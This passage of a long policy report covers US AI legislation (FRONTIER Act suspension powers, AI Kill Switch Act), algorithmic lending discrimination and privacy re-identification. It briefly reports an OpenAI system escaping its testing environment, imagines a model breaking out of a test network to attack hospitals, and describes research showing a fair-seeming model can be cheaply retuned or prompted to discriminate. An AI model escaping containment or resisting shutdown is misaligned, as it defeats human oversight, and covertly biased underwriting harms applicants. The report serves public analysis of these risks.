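That standard could be more permissive than it sounds. Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills a million people. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss of 100 lives, and a developer could claim that a new medical model will save more than that. The bill does not specify whether an assessor should accept this calculation or give extra weight to irreversible losses. Much will depend on the methods the government approves when it licenses assessors.

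A company hires its own assessor, which creates a conflict of interest. The bill therefore requires assessors to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the industry. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to revoke an assessor's licence if the models it verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the assessor had identified the problem and the developer had failed to act on its advice. But the bill also protects licensed assessors from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for death or serious physical injury that they cause through wilful misconduct. A careless assessor would therefore mainly risk losing its licence.

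### The power to suspend development

An assessor might find that an unreleased model can break out of the company's test network and attack hospitals. If the assessor decides that this is an "imminent catastrophic risk", it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who can then issue a provisional order suspending the model's development, release or internal use. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too urgent.

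A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The company has ten days to request a hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of receiving the request. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at that time. A company that defies an order faces a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful defiance is a crime. The order also covers modified versions of the model and later models that developers train substantially on its outputs, so a company cannot escape the order by renaming the model.

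It is less clear than the power's name suggests how early the Secretary could act. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Under a literal reading, if a model poses such a chance today, the risk is "present" even if the disaster would be years away. A court might well decide that "imminent" requires more. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the licensed-assessor model, evidently reads the power narrowly, because it asked for tools to make companies close gaps in their safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent.

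Other safety groups also wanted changes. One had said the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, said the July bill was better but still needed critical changes, according to the title of its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

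The bill assigns catastrophic risk to the federal government and present harms to the states, rather than ranking present harms lower. States could not impose new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting, which would affect frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. They would keep their general laws, their protections for minors and their rules on how businesses use AI, so a tenant wrongly refused housing would still turn to the same agencies and courts.

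### Whether he changed his mind

In 2023, Obernolte called fears about advanced AI poorly defined, dismissed the idea of evil robots, and doubted that the government had much authority to order a pause. But the bill he later introduced defines the feared harms in specific terms, including a dollar amount, and would create the authority to order a pause. One clause covers AI that, without meaningful human oversight, commits an act that would be murder if a person did it.

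In two public explanations of the FRONTIER Act, Obernolte does not say that his earlier view was wrong or that he now expects machines to take over. In his office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), he says that AI is "advancing rapidly" and that the bill will protect Americans from catastrophic risk. In the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026), he says that the bill was "a long time in the making".

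Much of his earlier position survives in the bill. A good definition could always have met his complaint about definitions. In 2023 he already worried that AI would assist cybercrime, and in 2024 that it would make people with bad intentions more productive, so the clause on weapons extends an old concern. He told the Ripon Society in 2024 that Congress should regulate AI through ten bills a year rather than one large act, and that the rules needed support from both parties to last. Splitting up the draft and writing it with a Democrat fits that advice. Even the pause differs from a six-month halt to an industry's most advanced work, since a 90-day order against one model is much narrower.

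The clause on models that evade control is the real change from Obernolte's earlier position, because it treats as foreseeable something he had left out of his list of serious risks. He also has not explained why his earlier objection about unscrupulous developers and China no longer applies, even though the bill binds only companies that operate in American commerce.

One popular explanation, that events in July forced the change, accounts for some of the support for the bill better than it accounts for Obernolte's decision to write it. He and Trahan had published their draft nearly seven weeks before the news that an OpenAI system had broken out of its testing environment. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and a sponsor, cited that news the week it came out.

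State laws gave Obernolte another motive. He had been warning about a patchwork of state AI laws since at least February 2025, and by 2026 several states had their own rules on catastrophic risk. A federal law that replaces those rules has to cover the same subject. Obernolte told the Los Angeles Times that nobody wants "50 different state requirements" for a product. He could believe that without being any more worried about loss of control, so his sponsorship is weaker evidence of a change of mind than it first appears. Most likely, more capable systems and workable definitions removed his objection to regulating, and the state laws made a federal law urgent. His view of how likely the worst outcomes are may have changed much less.

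### Congress from September to December 2026

By September both chambers had proposals, but neither had passed one. Stan (2026), citing a Reuters story, reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws. Two days later, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the midterm elections was essentially gone, though a few senators were still trying.

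The House Science Committee had cleared its share of the Obernolte and Trahan package, but no part of the package had reached the floor. On 16 September, 107 Democrats asked Republican Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and hold votes on AI safeguards. Saxena reports that Obernolte, who called the process "frustratingly slow", told an industry conference the next day that he hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a combined bill ready for a vote in December.

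President Trump preferred voluntary measures. He had signed an executive order that largely asked AI companies to restrain themselves, and the Los Angeles Times columnist took this as a sign that he was becoming more open to regulation. His administration had also opposed a Republican's frontier AI bill in Utah that February, calling it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

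The elections on 3 November gave Democrats both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). This is weak evidence of which risks voters want Congress to take up first, because the poll combined AI with data centres. The same voters passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres, which are a present grievance about land, power and water.

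A Democratic majority also can't legislate alone. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) pointed out that any bill must survive a veto from an administration that wants light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Democrats would therefore need about 30 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

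Lieu hoped to pass a narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, before the new Congress began. He introduced it with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. The shutdown requirement is similar in aim to the interruptibility research that Bostrom's institute had proposed in 2016, but it doesn't specify how companies can keep control of a system that resists.

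The bill covers a system only if training it cost more than $100 million in computing and it earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year. It also excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast observed that the OpenAI breach that preceded the bill began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it. The FRONTIER Act would reach further here because its emergency power extends to development and internal use.

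By then the partnership behind the FRONTIER Act was under strain. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported that she might proceed without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes. A single national standard had been one of his main reasons for supporting the bill, so the change removes much of what he wanted, although he has not publicly given this as his reason for not signing on.

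Trahan's revision would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. In 2016 the White House said people had "long speculated" about this process, and counted it among the concerns that should have little impact on policy. At the start of December 2026, Trahan had not published the revised bill's text. The House and Senate had passed neither the FRONTIER Act nor the AI Kill Switch Act, and both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless they become law first.

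## Discriminatory lending: the precedent and what AI changes

Neither of those bills would help a family that a lender's model has wrongly refused. The family would have to rely on credit law, most of which Congress wrote between 1968 and 1977. Sherman's remark that earlier technologies caused the same harm is easier to check for mortgages than for most things, because lenders have had to publish data on home loans since 1975.

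### From maps to scores

In the 1930s the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a federal agency, graded city neighbourhoods by lending risk and coloured the worst ones red on its maps. Its assessors marked neighbourhoods down for having Black residents. Historians disagree about how far private lenders relied on these maps. But the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures mortgages against default, applied similar standards, and lenders avoided Black neighbourhoods for decades. This practice became known as *redlining*. Lenders could do it without asking applicants their race, because they could infer it from the address.

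The Fair Housing Act of 1968 made discrimination in home loans illegal. Two years later the Fair Credit Reporting Act let people find out what credit bureaus had recorded about them and dispute mistakes. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 at first covered only sex and marital status, and Congress added race, age and other traits in 1976.

Loan officers continued to decide most applications by judgment. From 1989 lenders could buy a general-purpose credit score, which estimates how likely a person is to repay, based on their borrowing record. In the mid-1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy a large share of American mortgages, introduced automated underwriting. A lender enters the applicant's details, and the system, which does not use race or neighbourhood, recommends either approval or a closer look.

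The harm shrank over this period. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) compared lenders' decisions in 2018 and 2019 with a study of Boston in 1990. In the Boston data, lenders refused Black and Hispanic applicants about 8 percentage points more often than white applicants with similar finances. In the newer national data, the gap was 2 points for Black applicants and about 1 point for Hispanic and Asian applicants. Bhutta and colleagues attribute the change to better compliance with fair-lending law. But automated underwriting spread over the same years, so the comparison can't separate the law's effect from the software's.

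These figures cover only applicants whose finances looked similar. Lenders refused about 18 percent of all Black applicants in 2018 and 2019, more than twice the rate for white applicants. Most of that difference was associated with lower credit scores and heavier borrowing, which Bhutta and colleagues attribute partly to discrimination elsewhere, such as in the labour market.

### What a refused applicant can do

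A lender that refuses a loan must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving the complete application. It must give the specific main reasons or explain that she can ask for them, and saying that her score was too low isn't enough. If a credit report counted against her, the lender must also name the bureau that supplied it, and she can get a free copy and dispute the errors. These rules work well when, for example, the bureau has recorded a debt that belongs to someone with the same name.

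But the notice describes only one decision. The lender usually identifies the reasons by finding which inputs lowered the applicant's score most, and she can't tell from those reasons whether the same model rejects other people like her unusually often. Checking that requires the lender's records, which is why regulators have mattered so much in this field.

With the records, a plaintiff or regulator can bring a case for disparate treatment or for disparate impact. A disparate-impact case usually goes through three steps:

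1. The plaintiff shows that a particular policy or model causes a gap between groups.
2. The lender shows that the policy serves a legitimate business need.
3. The plaintiff shows that a less discriminatory alternative would serve that need.

Lenders have argued at the second step that any input that predicts default is acceptable. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2019), in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, read the court rulings more strictly. Their example is an applicant's high school, which may predict default because it is correlated with family wealth that the lender can't see. But if the school is still correlated with race among people of equal wealth, using it penalises some applicants for something other than their ability to repay. Bartlett and colleagues would allow the input only if it is uncorrelated with race after controlling for wealth and similar factors.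 They would never let a lender justify a racial gap by its profit margin.

Modern software has made the third step more practical. Many different models can predict defaults about equally well while approving different people. An analyst can train dozens of them, dropping some inputs and limiting the weight of others, and compare how many people from each group each model approves at the same expected default rate. The law does not specify how much accuracy a lender must give up to narrow the gap in approval rates. Some lenders also fear that choosing a model based on its racial results is itself disparate treatment, even if the model does not use race as an input.

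### A proxy in numbers

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for the same mortgage. The model receives their postcodes but not their group membership. It approves 70 percent of applicants from some postcodes and 30 percent from the rest.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants from favoured postcodes | 750 | 300 |
| Approved there (70%) | 525 | 210 |
| Applicants from other postcodes | 250 | 700 |
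| Approved there (30%) | 75 | 210 |
| Total approved | 600 | 420 |

The model approves 60 percent of applicants in group A and 42 percent in group B. Within any type of postcode, the two groups have the same chance of approval, so the whole gap comes from where people live.

The ratio of the approval rates is 42 divided by 60, or 0.70. Analysts often compare this ratio with the four-fifths rule, which federal agencies adopted for hiring in 1978. It treats a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. Group B would need 480 approvals to reach 0.80. Lending law has no such fixed threshold, and the rule can miss large gaps in refusal rates. In the national figures above, lenders refused Black applicants more than twice as often as white applicants, yet the ratio of approval rates would still be above 0.80 because lenders approve most people in both groups.

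In a disparate-treatment case, a court would ask whether the lender chose these postcodes to disfavour group B. The table doesn't show why the lender chose them, but an email from a manager explaining the choice might.

In a disparate-impact case, the plaintiff would meet the first step by showing the gap and its cause. The lender might then show that people in the other postcodes default more often. Suppose the plaintiff's expert replaces the postcode with savings and a record of rent payments, and the new model approves 580 people from group A and 510 from group B with the same default rate. The ratio rises to 0.88, and the lender makes 70 more loans. The lender would then struggle to justify keeping the old model. If the new model doubled the default rate, the lender would probably win.

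### What lenders' own records show

Outside researchers rarely see everything an underwriter sees. The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, reported in 2021 that lenders were much more likely to refuse Black applicants than white applicants who looked similar in the public mortgage data. Lenders' trade groups objected that the public data leave out credit scores, so the applicants may not have been similar.

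Bhutta and colleagues could test this objection because they had the confidential data, which included credit scores, debts and the automated recommendations. Adding these explained most of the gap in refusals. They then asked whether the remaining 1 or 2 points also came from something they couldn't see, such as an applicant's savings. They measured each lender's strictness by how often it refused white applicants with a given set of finances. If minority applicants were weaker on the unseen factors, the strictest lenders should have the largest remaining gaps, and they did. The most lenient lenders had gaps close to zero.

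The study therefore supports the lenders' point about missing variables, but it tests only for disparate treatment. Bhutta and colleagues note that many lenders add stricter standards to the automated recommendation, and that these fall more heavily on minority applicants. Lenders may not be able to justify all of these standards, since the government bears most of the risk on the loans. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, however, found that minority borrowers had less access to loans than otherwise identical white borrowers, even at the same bank and with the same loan officer. Automated underwriting was associated with smaller gaps in access but slightly larger gaps in cost.

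Bartlett and colleagues found a way to study what borrowers pay for mortgages without worrying about missing variables. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guarantee a lender against default for a fee that depends on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. Two borrowers in the same brackets for both measures therefore cost the lender the same in credit risk, so if one pays more interest, the lender must have had a reason other than credit risk.

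A 2019 draft paper found that Black and Latino borrowers paid 7.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more in interest on loans to buy a home and 3.6 more on refinancing. On a $300,000 loan, 7.9 basis points is about $237 in the first year. The gaps were smaller at online lenders that relied on algorithms, at 5.3 and 2.0 basis points. The draft also reported, as a preliminary result, that these lenders did not discriminate in approvals.

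People still cite the draft of *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* as evidence that algorithms discriminate 40 percent less, but the published version (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) revises that finding. It reports that gaps between minority and other borrowers were similar at online and other lenders for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans, and smaller at online lenders only for some FHA loans. It also lowers the estimated cost to minority borrowers from $765 million a year to over $450 million.

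An algorithm could easily produce such a gap without any hostility. Bartlett and colleagues suggest that lenders may charge more to people who are less likely to shop around, or who live where few lenders compete. A human loan officer can guess who those people are, but software trained on data from thousands of customers may identify them more accurately. Removing the face-to-face meeting takes away one source of discrimination, but lenders still have the same profit motive.

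### Better prediction and thin files

*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) used US mortgage data to compare default predictions from a traditional statistical formula with those from machine learning, in which software finds the patterns for itself. Machine learning was more accurate, which should in principle help good borrowers whom cruder methods overlook, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to gain from the change.

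There are two possible reasons. A flexible model can learn real relationships that the older formula missed, for example that a large loan is risky mainly for someone with an unsteady income. It can also combine permitted inputs to reconstruct a characteristic the lender deliberately left out, which Fuster and colleagues call triangulation. Deleting race from the data prevents neither. According to a summary by FinRegLab, a research organisation, Fuster and colleagues found that approvals would probably rise for every group, while average prices could rise for Black and Hispanic borrowers. Such a model would benefit people who were previously refused but might raise prices for those who would have got a loan anyway.

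Part of the problem is the records available to any model. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, matched the credit files of 50 million Americans with property and demographic data to test how well a widely used credit score predicted default. Since refused applicants had no mortgage to default on, the researchers checked whether those applicants repaid other debts, such as car loans. The score's accuracy was 7 to 9 percent lower for minority and low-income applicants.

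Blattner and Nelson then tried to repair the model by training separate models for each group, giving minority borrowers more weight in training, and using machine learning on hundreds of details from the credit files. None of this narrowed the accuracy gap much. A credit file gives a model little to learn from when the borrower has had few loans or has borrowed for only a few years. Such differences between files were the main cause of the accuracy gap and explained about half of it.

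Imprecise credit scores hurt applicants who are more likely to repay than their records suggest. For example, an applicant who would certainly repay may have had only one credit card. A cautious lender can't distinguish her from someone with the same short record who will default, so it may refuse both. Blattner and Nelson estimate that making scores equally precise for everyone would cut the gap in approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants would correct refusals that were also inefficient for the lender.

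This limits what a search for a less discriminatory model can achieve if every candidate model uses the same credit files. New data, such as rent payments, may help more than new modeling methods. No model can change the fact that a person who can't get credit doesn't build the record that would earn her credit later.

### Language models as underwriters

The models in those studies make one prediction from tables of numbers. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can read an entire application, including the applicant's name and city. Lenders do not yet use large language models as standard tools for scoring risk, and these models usually do worse than established methods on tables of numbers. But some firms have begun to use agents built on them to assist loan officers, and researchers have tested how these systems behave.

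In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) took real mortgage applications, varied the applicant's race and credit score, and asked eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta for recommendations. In the August 2025 version, a Black applicant needed a credit score about 52 points higher than an otherwise identical white applicant to get the same approval rate. This replaces the figure of about 120 points from an earlier draft, reported in National Mortgage News' *Telling AI not to be biased surprisingly works*. The gap in approvals was 8.5 percentage points at average credit scores and 13.3 points at low ones.

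In the main experiment the prompt stated the applicant's race outright, which a lender would not do. But the models also produced gaps when Bowen and colleagues left race out and gave only a name or city that suggested it. Telling the main test model to "use no bias" eliminated the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates from 35 to 14 basis points. It is encouraging that one sentence had this much effect, but someone has to remember to include it.

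*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), which tested five models as loan officers, also found that racial gaps in interest rates generally shrank when the prompt included more financial detail. But four of the five still showed larger gaps than an earlier study had found among real lenders after accounting for similar information.

The approval rates in a newer experiment look more reassuring. For *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) created 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typically white or typically Black. Gemma 3, an open model from Google that anyone can download and inspect, approved 27.27 percent of the applications with white names and 27.13 percent of those with Black names, a difference of two applications. Two other open models also treated the names alike. The researchers work at the Bank of England but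 wrote in a personal capacity, and they describe the paper as a preliminary draft.

Tripathy and Buckmann then looked inside Gemma. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which turns the text into a long list of numbers. The average difference between the numbers for white and Black names grew through almost all of Gemma's 48 layers and nearly vanished in the last. To test whether this difference could affect a decision, they multiplied it and added it back in the middle layers. At forty times its usual size, it turned almost all of 32 approvals for applicants with white names into refusals. Pushing applications with Black names in the opposite direction had much less effect. In another model, Qwen 2.5, the asymmetry was reversed.

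The evidence that the model retains information about race is stronger than the evidence that this information puts ordinary applicants at risk. The usual difference between names associated with different races was about 1 percent of the size of the model's internal numbers, so multiplying it by forty is a very large disturbance. Differences between names associated with the same race had less effect, but they were also smaller before any multiplication.

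A more practical worry is that a lender could easily bring the bias out. Tripathy and Buckmann had another AI model rewrite the underwriting instructions to lower approvals for Black names without mentioning race. With the most effective version, the model approved 37.6 percent of applicants with white names and 10 percent of those with Black names. Those instructions told it to consider the applicant's name, which a careful reviewer should notice. A version about "professional pedigree" did not mention names and still produced approval rates of 15.6 and 7.8 percent. The researchers also made the model consistently biased by retraining fewer than 6,000 of its 12 billion adjustable numbers, which cost less than a dollar in computing. A lender can therefore test a model, find it fair, and later make it unfair with a change that looks minor.

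AI can also make errors while processing a loan application, before the final decision. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on checking and preparing mortgage applications, using synthetic financial files. The best commercial model scored 80.8 percent on a measure that penalises both false alarms and missed items. The models also showed systematic bias in judging whether applicants with non-English names were foreign. The researchers' method of adjusting the models' confidence raised the best score to 83.6 percent and reduced the bias. Four of the nine authors work for Tidalwave, a mortgage software company, so independent tests would be useful. An error at this stage may never appear as a refusal, because the applicant may get more requests for documents and give up.

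### Credit law at the end of 2026

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. A year later the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from Regulation B, the rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments were opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*.

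The revised rule still covers proxies, but only those "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people based on a protected trait, as quoted in Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule*. In the postcode example, the lender would be safe under this rule unless someone could prove it chose the postcodes with that intention. A mortgage applicant could still bring a claim under the Fair Housing Act, but someone refused a car loan by the same model could not.

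Under the rule, lenders must still tell refused applicants the reasons for the refusal, but the ban on discouraging people from applying is narrower. *Fair Housing Groups Sue CFPB to Block New Anti-Discrimination Lending Rule* (Kearns, 2026) reports that fair-housing groups told a court lenders could now use targeted advertising to steer people away, which the groups call "digital redlining". Someone who doesn't apply because they never saw the advertisement receives no notice of reasons. The rule also stops for-profit lenders from using race or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programmes, which may remove one way for people with little credit history to build one.

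Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and another nonprofit filed the first in May 2026, together with BLDS and SolasAI, two companies that help lenders find and reduce discrimination in their models. The companies have a commercial interest in the outcome, but they also know better than most whether such searches work. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule, according to Mondaq, so it applies while the case continues. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second lawsuit on 29 October, according to Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

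The main legal dispute is whether the Act's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits covers disparate impact. The plaintiffs say that the Supreme Court used the same phrase when it recognised disparate impact in employment law in 1971. The bureau replies that the Act lacks the language about effects that courts have relied on in other statutes. This argument has some force, because the 2015 decision on the Fair Housing Act relied partly on a catch-all phrase that the credit statute does not contain. But regulators had read the credit statute to cover effects for nearly fifty years, and Congress left that reading in place. Judges no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of a statute, so borrowers who sue on their own may persuade a court to reject the bureau's view.

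States can also act under their own laws. In July 2025 the attorney general of Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student-loan company. She alleged that its underwriting model put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by using the average default rate at an applicant's college, and that the company had failed to test the model for such effects. The use of college default rates closely resembles the high-school example that Bartlett and colleagues used six years earlier. But a state protects its own residents, and an applicant with the same profile in another state may have no one to bring the case.

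### How much of this is familiar

Sherman was right that wrongful refusals predate AI, and the use of proxies is as old as redlining. The scale is also less new than it seems, because most lenders have relied on the same few credit scores and the same two automated systems since the 1990s, so an error could already affect an applicant at several banks. Applicants couldn't inspect the formulas for those scores either.

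The number of possible proxies has changed more. In the 1930s a person had to draw the red line, and in the 1990s a person had to choose the inputs to a score. A machine-learning model can now build a proxy from hundreds of harmless details, and a language model can use an applicant's name as one, even if the name is in the file only for correspondence. Either can happen without anyone at the lender knowing.

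AI also makes discrimination easier to detect. The Boston economists had to survey lenders for extra information. Tripathy and Buckmann could give a model 1,500 pairs of invented applicants and record every answer, which nobody could do with a loan officer. If a lender finds a gap this way, it can change the model and run the same test again. This makes the disparate-impact remedy more workable than it was when Congress and the courts developed it.

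But the remedy works only if somebody runs the test. The law against deliberate discrimination remains in force and seems to have prevented much of it in mortgage approvals. That law is poorly suited to proxies that a machine finds by itself, because there may be no intent to prove. Disparate-impact law covered such cases, but the federal government has withdrawn it from most lending other than mortgages just as these cases are becoming more likely. Under the new rule, a lender that looks for proxies and keeps the ones it finds creates evidence against itself, so a lender can more easily deny intent if it never looks.

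## Loss of privacy: from cameras to language models

Lenders must tell applicants when they refuse them a mortgage, but companies and agencies usually don't tell people when they intrude on their privacy, so nobody has figures for privacy like those for home loans. Sherman told the House that people have faced this harm before, and that claim can still be checked by looking at what earlier technologies did and how long the law took to respond.

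### Three technologies and the laws that followed

In 1888 George Eastman began selling the Kodak, a box camera that an amateur could carry in the street. In 1890 two Boston lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, published "The Right to Privacy" in the Harvard Law Review. They argued that when a portrait required the sitter to hold still, the sitter could rely on an agreement with the photographer, which a court could enforce. Once a stranger could photograph people without their knowledge, there was no agreement to enforce. Warren and Brandeis therefore asked judges to recognise a right "to be let alone" that applied against everyone.

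Judges were slow to recognise a right to privacy. In 1902 New York's highest court ruled against Abigail Roberson, a young woman whose portrait a flour company had printed on thousands of advertisements without asking her. The decision was unpopular, and the next year the state legislature banned the use of a person's name or picture in advertising without written consent. Georgia's supreme court recognised a broader right in 1905, and most states eventually followed. But these laws mainly restrict what people may do with a photograph. Photographing a stranger in a public street is still generally legal, and people have got used to it.

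Government computers raised the problem of files. In 1965 a committee of social scientists proposed that the federal government bring its statistical records together in one national data centre. Congress held hearings the next year, and the plan died, but the worry outlived it. In 1973 an advisory committee to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare set out five principles, now known as the fair information principles, for anyone who keeps records about people:

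- No system of personal records should be secret.
- People should be able to find out what their records contain and how the record keeper uses them.
- Information that someone gave for one purpose should not serve another without that person's consent.
- People should be able to correct their records.
- The record keeper must make sure that the data are reliable and take precautions against misuse.

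Congress wrote much of this into the Privacy Act of 1974, but the Act applies to federal agencies and not to most private companies. It also lets an agency share records for any "routine use" that is compatible with the reason it collected them, and agencies have interpreted that phrase broadly. The Senate wanted a permanent board to oversee the rules, but the final law created only a temporary commission to study the subject.

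Congress has passed no comparable law for the commercial internet, though it protected children's data in 1998. In May 2000 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, asked Congress for a general law on consumer privacy online. Congress heard about the later risk in the same month, when Sherman gave his first speech on engineered intelligence.

| Technology | First broad law in response | Delay |
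|---|---|---|
| Portable camera (1888) | New York's statute of 1903 | 15 years |
| Federal data banks (national centre proposed in 1965) | Privacy Act of 1974 | 9 years |
| Commercial internet (fully open to business from 1995) | California's state law of 2018; no general federal law | 23 years for California; 31 so far for Congress |

The length of each delay depends on the starting date chosen. Counting from 1951, when the Census Bureau received its first computer, the delay for data banks would be 23 years instead of nine.

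### The failed federal bills

Congress came closest to passing a comprehensive privacy law in 2022, when the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2. The full House never voted on it. Mondaq's *House GOP Unveils Landmark Comprehensive Privacy Draft Alongside GLBA Proposal* (2026) attributes this to two disagreements: California's representatives did not want a federal law to override their state's rules, and Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, wanted individuals to have a stronger right to sue. Cantwell co-sponsored a successor in 2024, which passed a subcommittee in May but stalled before the full committee could vote on it in June.

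In April 2026 House Republicans tried again with the SECURE Data Act, which they wrote without Democrats. According to *April 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), the bill would let people see and delete the data companies hold on them and set up a register of data brokers, which collect and sell personal information. It would also override the privacy laws that at least twenty states had passed, and only officials could enforce it. Business groups support a single standard because complying with many different laws is expensive, especially for small companies.

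The bill also limits how much data companies may collect, but Null (2026), in *Congress's New Privacy Bill Is Built on Empty Promises*, considers the limit worthless. It would hold companies to the purposes they disclose to customers, usually in a privacy policy, and the law already requires companies to honour what they promise there. Null also objects that the bill only repeats that illegal discrimination is illegal. If a lender's model used personal data in a way that unintentionally excluded minority borrowers, the bill would give them no more protection than the new federal credit rule does.

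Kerry (2026), in *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round*, thought the draft would deepen the divisions a successful bill must overcome. StateScoop (2026) reported that the subcommittee hearing on 3 June did split by party. In September Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of IAPP, a privacy organisation, called the chance of passing a law before the end of the year "vanishingly small". He told Quinlan (2026), in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, that few legislative days remained and listed catastrophic AI risk among the subjects competing for them.

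The bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first. Democrats will then control both chambers. They have backed a federal minimum that states can exceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Privacy Bill to Replace State Laws Floated by House GOP*, so they are unlikely to revive the bill in its present form. Meanwhile, new state privacy laws take effect in Oklahoma, Louisiana and Alabama in 2027 and in Vermont in 2028.

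### How three ordinary facts single out a person

Privacy laws usually exempt data that no longer identify anyone, so a great deal depends on whether removing names is enough. Suppose a hospital publishes its patients' diagnoses without names, but leaves in each patient's birth date, sex and postcode. Take a postcode with 10,000 residents whose ages are spread evenly over 80 years. There are about 29,200 possible birth dates (80 × 365), and counting both sexes makes 58,400 combinations, far more than there are residents. The chance that none of the other 9,999 residents shares a particular woman's combination is

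(1 − 1/58,400)^9,999 ≈ 0.84

About 84 percent of the residents therefore have a combination that no one else shares. In a postcode with 30,000 residents, the share falls to about 60 percent. If the hospital gives only the year of birth, there are 160 combinations for the 10,000 residents, so about 62 people share each one and almost nobody has a unique combination.

Someone who wants to match a name to a diagnosis then needs a second list with names and the same three facts. In 1997 Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, compared medical records of Massachusetts state employees with the Cambridge voter roll, which she bought for $20. Six voters had Governor William Weld's birth date. Three of them were men, and only Weld lived in his postcode, so she could identify his medical record.

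Sweeney later used the 1990 census to estimate that the three facts single out 87 percent of Americans. In 2006 Philippe Golle, another computer scientist, repeated the calculation and got 61 percent for 1990 and 63 percent for 2000. The lower figures fit the arithmetic above better, because many Americans live in large postcodes. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) still cites 87 percent without mentioning the correction.

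Even 61 percent is a majority, but a person who is unique in the population is not automatically identifiable, because a voter roll omits everyone who has not registered. If an unregistered man in the same postcode had shared Weld's birth date, the record could have been that man's.

Later researchers showed that less obvious details can also identify people. As Lermen and colleagues recount, one team linked anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews using only a few titles. Another found that four records of where and when a person had been were enough to single out 95 percent of people in a mobile-phone dataset. Obernolte, who put privacy first among his concerns, had this kind of matching in mind when he told Fox News that AI could "re-aggregate" data that someone had supposedly separated. But all these methods needed data that was already organized in tables, and most of what people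 write online is not.

### What a model repeats

Language models learn from enormous collections of text and can sometimes reproduce parts of it word for word. In 2021 researchers recovered about 600 passages of training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. One contained a real person's name, email address and phone number.

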